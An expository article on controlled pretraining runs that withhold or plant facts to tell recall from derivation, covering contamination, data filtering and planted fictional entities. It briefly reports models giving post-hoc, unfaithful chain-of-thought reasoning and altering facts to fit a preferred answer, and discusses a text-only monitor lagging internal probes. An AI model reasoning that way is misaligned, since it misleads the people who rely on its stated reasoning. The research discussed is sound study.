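# Controlled Pretraining Runs That Withhold or Plant Specific Facts

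## What can a controlled pretraining run show?

A controlled pretraining run tests how a specific change in the training data affects a language model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Researchers change the corpus in one known way, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on the unchanged text. The comparison can help show where an answer came from, which researchers can't determine from the finished model alone.

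One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. A model that writes a correct function may have worked it out from what it had learned about lists and loops, or it may have seen the solution in training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found the same exercise already solved there. The variable names differ, a technical comment replaces the question, and the function calls itself where the benchmark's solution uses a stack. Olmo 3 could therefore produce a correct answer either way.

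A model recalls an answer when the training data stated it, and derives an answer when the data didn't state it but the model reached it by combining or generalising from what was there. Leakage is the unintended presence in the data of something the tester believed absent, whether as a paraphrase (such as a reworded function), a fragment or a later annotation. In such cases the tester lacks provenance, a record of where, when and how often the fact appeared in training.

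Derivation comes in degrees, and the weakest is not very impressive. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, though Olmo 3 had scored near chance there to begin with. The gain on unseen items counts as derivation under the definition above, but the training examples were so close to the test that few people would say the model had worked something out.

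### Why weaker evidence fails

Asking the model to show its work may not help, because it may have settled on its answer before it writes the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this "post-hoc reasoning". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports signs of this in an evaluation that included 15 frontier models. Some models altered their facts from one version of a question to another to support an answer they already leaned towards.

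In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when a model's final answer becomes available during its reasoning. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations partway through the reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, and they had another model, the monitor, judge from the text alone whether the first had reached a conclusion. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly need recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could name the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two gaps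 differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Some written reasoning contributes to a model's answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports this. In its tests, models that eventually answered correctly had the answer after the first step in fewer than 5% of trials. Steps that contribute to the answer show that the model computed something between question and answer, but they don't show whether the answer, or the full series of steps leading to it, was in the training data. A student can similarly reproduce a memorised proof in which every line depends on the one before.

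Searching the corpus instead is hard even for names, which string search handles badly. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that documents also call "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Adding aliases to the search brings in noise, since Buffalo is also a city. The paper's Wikipedia-based corpus links each detected mention, including pronouns, to the entity it refers to, and each entity to the training steps in which it occurs. Retrieval through these links beat string-based methods on 66.3–80.4% of entities and kept its precision above 97%, while the precision of string search fell as low as 27%. This is about as good as provenance for real facts gets, but the corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens, roughly 0.09% of what OLMo 2 trained on, and the links track people, places and things, so they don't cover knowledge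 such as a method for flattening lists.

The record is worse for methods. Spiesberger and colleagues took pairs of test and training items that share the same underlying task in different words, and applied the filters that AI developers use to keep test questions out of training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All of them together removed 10.87% for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.57% for MBPP. Every MBPP problem had at least one such duplicate, in a search that covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining mix. These results depend partly on a broad definition of a duplicate, which includes training items that pose a more general version of the test problem. That definition seems right here, because a model that has the general solution need not derive much to solve the special case.

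The remaining shortcut is to correlate a model's accuracy with how often facts appear in its corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, for instance Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly where the corpus held around ten such documents, and above 55% where it held ten thousand. This correlation alone doesn't show that the documents taught the answers, because frequent facts are also popular facts and may be easier to guess. Kandpal and colleagues checked difficulty against human raters, who did best on the rarest questions, the reverse of the models' pattern. However, the raters had background text in front of them, so their scores reflect how easy the text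 was to understand and are weak evidence of how easy the answers are to guess without it. A second confound matters more here. A much-discussed fact usually has much-discussed premises (the facts from which one could derive it), so a model that has had more opportunities to memorize the fact has usually also had more opportunities to derive it.

### The comparison

Let D be a set of documents and Y some outcome, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly or the probability it gives to the right answer. Then

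effect of D = Y(trained with D) − Y(trained without D)

with all else equal: the same architecture, the same starting weights, the same remaining documents in the same order, the same number of training steps. Each training condition is an arm of the experiment, and models that differ only in D are matched models.

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) write the same idea in statisticians' notation for potential outcomes. The effect of a document x, introduced at training step g, on the model saved at a later step c is Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞), where ∞ stands for "never". Anyone with the model can measure the first term, but no amount of probing that model can measure the second, because it did train on x. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

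The difference between the two arms can mislead on its own, so each arm's score matters too. If a model answers correctly when trained with D and fails when trained without it, the correct answer depended on D. If both arms fail, the run shows only that these models did not derive the answer. If both succeed, the difference is near zero, and the model trained without D may have derived the answer from the remaining data, or the answer may have leaked into that data. Evidence of derivation therefore depends mostly on how far the score without D is above chance.

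A second training run can show how a model performs without the relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model. They sampled 100 trivia questions from each band of document frequency, deleted every relevant document from the corpus, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell markedly on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly at all on those that had few, most of which the original model had already failed. The two models were not perfectly matched, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which left it slightly weaker overall. Comparing the models only on questions with deleted documents, as the study did, does not correct for this difference.

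Documents can also be withheld at random. For *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models per corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models therefore trained on any given document and roughly 300 did not. The difference between the two groups' average accuracy on that document estimates the effect of training on it, and the same runs provide an estimate for every document. The largest effects they list reach 65 percentage points, for a press notice typed in capitals. Formulaic announcements about stock options scored under 4 because many near-copies remained in the training data when any one of them was withheld, so a tiny effect can mean that the withheld set D was too small.

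Lesci and colleagues object that averaging over many runs measures what an architecture tends to memorise rather than what a particular model has memorised. They instead use a single run and compare documents the model has trained on with held-out documents across checkpoints. This method gives averages for batches of documents, so it can't show whether the model has memorised a particular one. The average over runs is useful for asking whether models of a certain kind can derive a fact, but not for auditing one released model.

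Even closely matched runs can differ by chance. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same weights, on the same documents in the same order, and got different results. They attribute the differences to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, and they repeated each condition three or five times. A gap of a point or two between a single pair of runs is therefore not convincing evidence of an effect.

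### Withholding and planting

Researchers can create the two arms by withholding real facts or by planting invented ones. Withholding a fact keeps the subject real, with all its connections to other knowledge, which suits questions about real chemistry or history. The weakness is that deleting the text a filter flags does not prove the fact is absent, because the remaining text may still state or imply it.

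Nadkarni and colleagues tested facts that OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters had just learned, such as the country in which a town lies. They replaced every document in the latest batch of training data that mentioned both the town and the country, then repeated the training on that batch. Accuracy dropped, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. The possible reasons they list are mentions in earlier batches, chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly, and other terms that the model represents in a similar way. Only some of these would count as derivation, and the experiment cannot show which ones explain the result.

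A stricter version replaced every document that mentioned either name, which amounted to 17.3–43.7% of the batch. This stopped the learning entirely, but it also removed most of what the model could have reasoned from. The central difficulty with withholding is that deletions that make a fact's absence more certain also tend to remove the premises needed to derive it. Without those premises, a model will fail whether or not it could have derived the fact from them.

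A run can also plant facts instead of withholding them. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens after inserting texts about fictional but realistic entities. The original OLMo 2 model is the comparison, trained without those texts. No other text mentions these entities, so whatever the new model knows about them came from the inserted texts. It answered 25% of the questions about them correctly.

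The drawback of planting invented facts is that they are artificial. A made-up entity appears in a handful of clean descriptions, while a real one appears in thousands of documents that contradict each other, abbreviate, and take for granted what other documents explain. A model also can't derive a lone invented fact from the rest of the corpus, which has no bearing on it. An experiment on derivation therefore has to plant premises too, and vary them separately from the conclusion.

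Even a perfect log of insertions leaves open what counts as being present in the training data. In another part of the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment on verbatim memory. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. A useful record of provenance has to track content, including content that only partly overlaps with the target.

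### Which facts a model could derive

Some facts cannot be derived by reasoning. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about what a named woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. If that sentence is missing from the training data, nothing else in the data determines whether it is true. Their example of a systematic fact is 572 < 120523. Even if this pair of numbers never appears in the training data, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples.

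If an arbitrary fact is missing from the training data, a model can only guess it, because the remaining data don't favor the truth over countless plausible alternatives. Kalai and Vempala derive a lower bound on errors for calibrated models, whose stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. Such a model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts must be at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in training, minus some small correction terms. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, but it still may if it is too small to learn the underlying rule or fails to apply it.

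If researchers withhold an arbitrary fact from the training data and the model still states it reliably, the fact leaked. If the fact is systematic, the model may have derived it, but researchers have to rule out leakage before concluding that.

Real facts are often partly arbitrary and partly predictable. For example, Nadkarni and colleagues test the fact that Puerto Maldonado is in Peru. No rule implies this, but the Spanish name narrows down the possible countries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that scientific discoveries fit neither category. In their account, known data can make a hypothesis plausible without showing whether it is true. If each such hypothesis has an even chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery.

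This matters for proposals to keep hazardous knowledge, such as details about dangerous pathogens, out of training data. If a hazardous detail is arbitrary, removing every trace of it is enough, though that may be hard. If the detail follows from general principles, a sufficiently capable model may work it out from the principles in ordinary textbooks, even after the documents containing it are removed. Uzunoglu and colleagues provide the closest evidence that models can recover missing results. After training on materials science or genomics data, their models produced some exact chemical formulas and DNA modifications from test sets that postdate the models' knowledge cutoffs. However, those models had trained on data from the same field, which a developer worried about hazards would presumably have removed along with the answers.

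## How is a fact withheld from training?

To withhold a fact, researchers define it, find the documents that contain it and delete them. The hardest part is deciding how much to delete. They replace the deleted documents with other text so that the runs with and without the fact train on the same number of tokens, and they keep the data order and training settings the same. Then they check that the fact is gone.

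### Finding the documents

The withheld material can be an exact string, a statement in any wording, or a whole subject. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted harmful information on one subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, they tested whether filtering could make a model safer.

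People can't read a whole pretraining corpus, so classifiers have to find the documents to remove. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers. The one that used the least compute matched text against a list of worrying names. The most compute-intensive method prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against written rules. Another flagged documents that a model specialised in weapons text predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

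The researchers needed labelled documents to compare the classifiers. None existed, so they had Claude write some. Its answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, served as harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions served as harmless ones. The Sonnet classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if a classifier catches most harmful documents and flags few harmless ones.) Running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

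These scores did not predict pretraining results well. A model trained on data filtered with both the small classifier and the Sonnet one did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They chose to use the small classifier alone.

The classifier gives each document a score, and the researchers delete every document that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless science. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), with no significant drop on the harmless tests. Random guessing would give 25%, so the margin above chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction the study reports.

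The remaining 5.8 points could come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, from ordinary science that lets a model work out some answers, or from clues in the wording of the answer options. Chen and colleagues wanted a safer model and didn't need to separate these sources, but a reader can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the model derived the answers. The unfiltered model was also weak on these questions, so the experiment had little knowledge to remove.

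### Keeping the arms matched

Deleting text shortens the corpus, and a model trained on less text is worse at most things. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment had this problem. Chen and colleagues avoided it by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both arms had the same number of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained their filtered models twice on some of the remaining text to match the unfiltered model's token count.

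Any replacement changes what the experiment measures. If D is the deleted text and R is whatever takes its place, the comparison becomes

effect = Y(rest + D) − Y(rest + R)

This is the effect of training on D instead of R. It equals the effect of D alone only if R does not affect the outcome.

That condition can fail even when R is about unrelated subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia with and without its biology articles, for the same number of steps. The filtered models predicted articles on culture, geography and history better than the unfiltered one did, because more of their training was on those subjects. Such an improvement could also raise a filtered model's score on the target questions, if general knowledge helps to eliminate wrong answers.

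Replacing deleted documents with text from a neighbouring subject may help protect harmless knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, they replaced the documents deleted from one model's annealing stage with scientific text that used some of the same vocabulary but that their classifier had approved. This model scored 44.82% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 44.92% for the unfiltered model. A model with the same pretraining filter but a stricter annealing filter, which deleted every document with two or more suspect terms, scored 43.21%. This fits the idea that the added science limited the loss of harmless knowledge, but the difference is small, and the stricter filter also deleted nearly twice as many documents.

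This kind of replacement has a serious drawback in a test of derivation, because general biology is likely to contain the premises for a hazardous detail. If R is full of general biology, the filtered model may have read more premises than the unfiltered one, and its success would overstate what a model could derive from the rest of the original corpus. A third arm could keep D and replace some unrelated text with R. Comparing this arm with the unfiltered one would show how much R contributes.

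The order of the documents also matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 1.8% of their model's training tokens and otherwise kept the run equivalent to that of the original model. The two models finished with almost the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on held-out text, 2.6100 and 2.6088. The researchers also tried shuffling the original data, which appeared to disturb the loss more over the first ten training steps than their changes to the data did. Ten steps is a very short test, but it suggests that researchers should swap documents in place, because filtering a corpus and then reshuffling it adds a difference between the runs that is unrelated to the withheld fact.

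### Removing tokens instead of documents

A fact often takes up only one sentence of a long document about something else. Researchers who filter by document must then either delete the whole document, including its harmless content, or leave the fact in.

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on English documents, but the model picked up some basic French. A few of the documents contained French phrases, such as one a speaker quoted in the middle of an English sentence. Deleting every English page with a French phrase would be a very wasteful way to withhold French.

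Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this case as a reason to filter individual tokens. They tried to withhold medicine while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. It is meant to catch whole phrases, so all three words in "insert the catheter" should count as medical.

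Rathi and Radford then withheld the labelled tokens in two ways. Training normally adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts each token better from the tokens before it. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them no longer affect the weights. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

Loss masking is too weak for a test of derivation. The medical words remain in the model's input when it learns to predict the ordinary words that follow them, and Rathi and Radford note that it may form useful representations of them this way. Removal is stricter, but it leaves the surrounding sentence in place. The model can still learn something about the missing word from, for example, "The patient took [placeholder] for her headache and felt better within an hour."

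Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters and varying the share of tokens they filtered out from 3% to 50%. When the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered models were better at predicting biology text. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Keeping more knowledge of biology is useful for testing whether a model can derive a withheld medical fact, because a neighbouring subject is likely to supply many of the premises.

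Token filtering still depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random to simulate a worse classifier, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold could make up for a bad classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else. The classifier detects text about medicine, but the aim is to remove whatever improves a model's medical ability, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential text may not look medical at all. Missing this text is a problem for a developer, but a researcher testing derivation needs some of it to remain because it contains the premises the model is supposed to keep.

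### Three strengths of absence

When researchers report that a fact is absent from a corpus, they may mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

- The exact string is missing.
- Every paraphrase is missing, so no document states the fact in any words.
- Everything that entails the fact is missing, so nobody could work it out from the corpus.

Testing whether a model can derive a fact requires training data that omits the fact in every phrasing but keeps the premises that entail it. If only the exact string is removed, the model may recall a paraphrase. If all such premises are removed too, the model can only guess.

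Deleting every exact copy of a passage from the training data often fails to stop a model from reproducing it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

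Liu and colleagues also tried wider filters, which deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of n tokens with one of the passages. Deleting only full 50-token matches left 99.95% of the corpus. Deleting every five-token match left 69%, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages.

To find out why, the researchers took a few random passages that survived deletion and searched the corpus for similar text. They found near-duplicates of every one. Many web pages come from templates, like the pages of a genealogy site that ask where a family came from and change only the surname. Under the five-token filter, the survivors were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which take only very easy derivation to continue. Liu and colleagues found no case that required anything more creative, so the 40% figure mainly measures leakage.

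Bordt and Pawelczyk got a similar result in their replication, where the model completed 74.4% of the passages. They picked 1,000 passages that an earlier version of the model had memorised and replaced every exact copy with other training text. They also checked whether data from other experiments in the same run had reintroduced any of the passages. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate. The web has many slightly different copies of such text, which probably helps explain why the completion rate was even higher than in the original study.

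A model can also learn a withheld text from fragments of it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each of a few recent texts, including a news article and a social media post, that were very unlikely to be in the models' earlier training data. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the undamaged post. This is derivation by the definitions used here, since no copy contained the full text. But the copies together contained all of it, so the model only had to average out the noise.

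No comparable test exists for paraphrases, because no one can list every way of stating a fact. Researchers can report how thoroughly they searched, but they can't show that they removed every paraphrase. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested caught only a small share of reworded items.

### How wide should the filter be?

As an invented example, suppose researchers want to withhold the fact that the Quennet Bridge opened in 1846. A narrow filter deletes only the sentence that states the year. A medium filter deletes any document that mentions both "Quennet Bridge" and "1846". A broad filter deletes any document that mentions either.

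| Document | Narrow | Medium | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Quennet Bridge opened in 1846." (target) | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| "Quennet Bridge, 1846–1971." (paraphrase, in a photo caption) | kept | deleted | deleted |
| "The Quennet Bridge and the Sarrow Lighthouse opened in the same year." (premise) | kept | kept | deleted |
| "The Sarrow Lighthouse opened in 1846." (premise) | kept | kept | deleted |

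The researchers train a model on each version and ask it when the bridge opened. After the narrow filter, the model may answer correctly by recalling the caption, which is still in the data. After the medium filter, it can get the year only by combining the two premises, so a correct answer must be derived. After the broad filter, the model fails, but this doesn't show whether it could have combined the premises.

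In a real corpus, the medium filter would also make mistakes. It would keep a document saying that the new crossing at Quennet put the ferry out of business in 1846, which gives the fact away but doesn't use the bridge's full name. It would delete a guidebook that lists the opening dates of both the bridge and the lighthouse, and if no other document dates the lighthouse, a premise would be lost along with the target. An accurate token filter could delete the bridge's date and keep the lighthouse's.

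Shilov and colleagues compared two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed articles whose main topic was biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it left the model worse at predicting biology text than the weak one did. One reason may be that the weak filter let some biology through, since each article had only one label and an article on a disease can contain plenty of biology. Another may be that chemistry and medicine help a model predict biology it hasn't read. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but there are signs that knowledge carries over between the subjects. When only the biology articles were removed, the model also became worse at predicting the related subjects, even though they were all still in its training data.

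In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to withhold the Spanish ones. Leaving even a few of them in the training data quickly made the model better at Spanish. Their solution is to train on the unwanted text but confine most of what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, which they then delete. This method handles labelling mistakes better than withholding does and may suit a developer who wants a safer model, but it is less suitable for testing derivation because the model has trained on the fact.

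A withheld run tests whether a particular model derived the fact from the particular text that remained. A model that fails after a broad filter might have succeeded with more of the premises intact. Success is more general, because a model that can derive the fact from a small corpus should usually be able to derive it from a larger one that includes the same text. A correct answer after a broad filter is the most convincing result, because a broad filter leaves fewer places for a leak. After a failure, researchers can try narrower filters to see at which width the answer comes back, but they would still have to find out whether a premise or a leak brought it back.

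### Checking that the fact is gone

A developer who filters training data to remove a capability can check the result by testing the model. If the model can't answer, the filter worked well enough. Researchers studying whether a model can derive a withheld fact can't rely on this test, because a correct answer could mean that the model derived the fact or that the filter missed a copy of it. They have to show that the fact is absent by checking the training data.

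Chen and colleagues read a sample of the documents the filter removed and found that they did contain harmful information. This shows that the filter rarely flags harmless documents, but not how many harmful ones it missed. To find those, researchers have to search the retained text, preferably with a different method from the one used to build the filter, since the same classifier would miss the same documents again.

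Searching for every possible leak is impractical, but researchers can start from the questions that the model answered correctly. Liu and colleagues did this by searching for near-duplicates of the passages that the retrained model still completed. The search took so many resources that they ran it for only a few passages. It also works best for leaks that resemble the target. An indirect leak, such as a document about a new crossing that ruined a ferry business, would be much harder to find.

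Another check is whether a model trained on different data can also produce the answer. Liu and colleagues gave the surviving passages to GPT-2 and to a model they had trained on a separate part of the same web collection. If these models also complete a passage, it is probably predictable without training on any particular document. The check is imperfect because the other models may have trained on other copies of the same boilerplate. It is more informative for a fact like the year a bridge opened. If a model whose training data never mentioned the bridge also answers 1846, the question is too easy to guess and the researchers should drop it.

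## How is a fact planted with a known origin?

Researchers who plant an invented fact write every document that states it and can log each insertion. They therefore don't need to search for stray copies, as they would to withhold a fact.

A planted fact needs an invented entity, a claim about it, documents that word the claim in different ways, and test questions that the model never trains on. For example, in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented a drug called Hoibalbali that cures an invented disease, Blue Striped Axzazari. Language models wrote ten differently worded sentences stating this. After training on such sentences, the tested models had to name the cure and judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The researchers made 150 facts this way, 25 in each of six categories such as medicine and politics. They added the facts by fine-tuning finished models,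 so the results are only indirect evidence about pretraining.

### Why the details should be random

Suppose researchers invent 1,000 people and draw each person's birth city at random from a list of 200. Every city is equally likely, and the draw doesn't depend on the person's name or anything else about them. For a model that has read nothing about these people,

P(correct city | no exposure) = 1/200 = 0.5%

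A model that wasn't trained on the people's biographies should get about five of the 1,000 cities right, however much it knows about the world and however well it reasons. It would get more than 12 right only about once in 500 tests. If a model trained on the biographies gets 300 right, nearly all of those answers must come from the biographies.

An invented person's details have to be drawn independently, because otherwise the model can infer one from another. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies of invented people in the training data of *Hubble*, a set of open models. Each biography gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and unique ID. To make the people plausible, the researchers chose names, birthplaces and universities to fit the nationality, using statistics from a database of real people and places. Dora Sloan, for example,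 is an American born in Phoenix, Arizona. Models that had never trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from the name alone. A correct nationality is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on the biography, while a correct ID is very strong evidence because it is a long random string.

Drawing the details at random is better than asking a language model to invent them, because another language model may guess the same details. Some invented names also give away their meaning. For example, Davidson and colleagues used an entity called "Semanticora Bias", which would be an easy guess for a question about a bias involving the meanings of words.

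Researchers can check whether planted facts can be guessed by testing a model that never trained on them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* with 2,048 invented facts, including one that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. When they inserted no documents about a fact, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about it was around chance.

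### Why the wording should vary

A model can store a planted fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. When each person had a single biography, repeated many times, the models memorised the text but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to about 97% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

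If each person has only one biography, the model can learn to produce the person's employer from the exact sentences that come before it. The question doesn't contain those sentences, so the model lacks the cue it learned. When the wording and order vary across several biographies, the person's name is the only cue that always works, and the question includes it.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger training runs. After training on just 16 copies, their 8-billion-parameter model could almost always pick the right detail from a list when given the rest of a biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. Another model of the same size, trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies, did better on the name-only questions at high numbers of copies. Paraphrasing didn't always help, though. A model trained on paraphrased questions and answers from MMLU,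 a multiple-choice exam, failed to answer the original questions.

In a test of derivation, a model may fail to combine two planted premises because it stored one of them in a form that it can't use. Researchers should therefore ask the model about each premise separately before concluding that it can't reason from them.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained only on synthetic text, whereas a real model learns a fact while training on billions of words about other things. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and added passages about fictional entities to the ordinary data. They inserted some passages ten times, 100 training steps apart, and measured the probability of the correct answers throughout training. Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell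 as the model trained on other text. Knowledge built up when new exposures arrived before the model had forgotten the earlier ones. The models forgot exact copies faster than paraphrases, which is another reason to vary the wording.

### Testing what the model learned

Whether a model seems to know a planted fact also depends on the type of question. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models, two sizes from each of four families, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. For a while, their accuracy at judging whether Hoibalbali was the cure was well above chance, but they almost never named it when asked for the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to name the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

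A multiple-choice test may detect knowledge that an open question misses. Both are reasonable tests, but researchers need to use the same one in every arm. They should also compare results across studies carefully, because a fact that takes ten exposures to register on one test may take a hundred on another.

High scores can also be misleading. A model that trains on many sentences about Hoibalbali may learn only to associate the word with cures. It would then answer yes when asked whether Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, but also when asked whether it cures malaria. Davidson and colleagues included control queries to detect this. In some, they asked whether the invented drug cured a real disease, and the correct answer was no. In others, they asked about a real drug, such as which disease penicillin cures, and counted any answer as correct except the invented disease.

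Accuracy on the control queries changed little, so the researchers found little sign of spurious learning. However, they had used these same queries to choose their training settings, and rejected settings that hurt performance on them. The result shows that careful fine-tuning can avoid spurious learning, but not that spurious learning is rare. The second kind of control query is also very lenient, because a model could forget what penicillin does and still pass.

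### Inserting the texts

Wei and colleagues planted biographies, book passages, chat logs and benchmark questions during full pretraining runs. Many of these were real texts that the corpus might already contain, which would have made the planned number of copies wrong, so they cleaned the corpus first.

For planted texts of more than ten tokens, the researchers searched the corpus for matches and deleted the documents that contained them. A text of up to 40 tokens had to match in full, but for a longer one, a shared passage half its length was enough. Deleting every document that matched a short benchmark question could have removed too much, so they dropped the question instead if it already appeared in the corpus word for word. In total they deleted 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the corpus. They read through the matches and confirmed that they were genuine, but the method would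 miss paraphrases. That could be a problem for benchmark questions, but not for invented people, whom no other document describes.

The researchers then inserted the texts into the training sequences. Each sequence was 2,048 tokens long and usually contained several documents joined end to end, with a marker between them. For each insertion, they picked a random sequence, placed the planted text in a gap between two of its documents, and trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting the planted text. Everything else stayed in nearly the same order, so the models with and without planted texts remained closely matched. The planted texts had a small advantage because they always stayed whole, while ordinary documents often get split across two sequences.

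The researchers also randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer options for the smaller datasets. They gave the high counts to fewer texts. For every text with 256 copies, there were about ten with one copy and 28 with none. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

Randomising the counts provides a control group within a single model. The texts with zero copies come from the same sources as the others and differ from them only by chance, so

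effect of n copies = average score on texts with n copies − average score on texts with none

A comparison with a model trained on no planted texts also includes what the model learned about the planted texts in general. Models trained with planted texts assigned higher probability to even the zero-copy biographies than the unmodified models did, presumably because they had learned the template and the kinds of detail that go together. The formula above cancels this general learning and leaves what the model learned from copies of the particular text.

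### Dilution and timing

The main experiment used eight models, one for every combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the planted texts. This factorial design lets researchers change one factor while holding the other two fixed.

Each planted text had the same number of copies in both corpora, so the copies were five times further apart in the larger one. A text with 16 copies appeared about once every 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 31 billion in the larger. On nearly all of the tests, models trained on the larger corpus memorized less at a given number of copies, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. Larger models also needed fewer copies to memorize a text. The number of copies alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will learn a fact.

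To study timing, the researchers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The planted texts appeared only in the first or second half of training for two models, and only in one quarter for the other four. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than a model trained on them throughout.

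These results affect how to interpret a failed derivation, because the finished model may not know a premise even if it was in the training data and every copy was recorded. The same is true of a withheld fact that leaks into the data. A leaked copy matters most near the end of training, so researchers should search that part of the data most carefully. This is especially important for models with an annealing stage, which comes last and often contains the text richest in facts.

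### How much exposure does a fact need?

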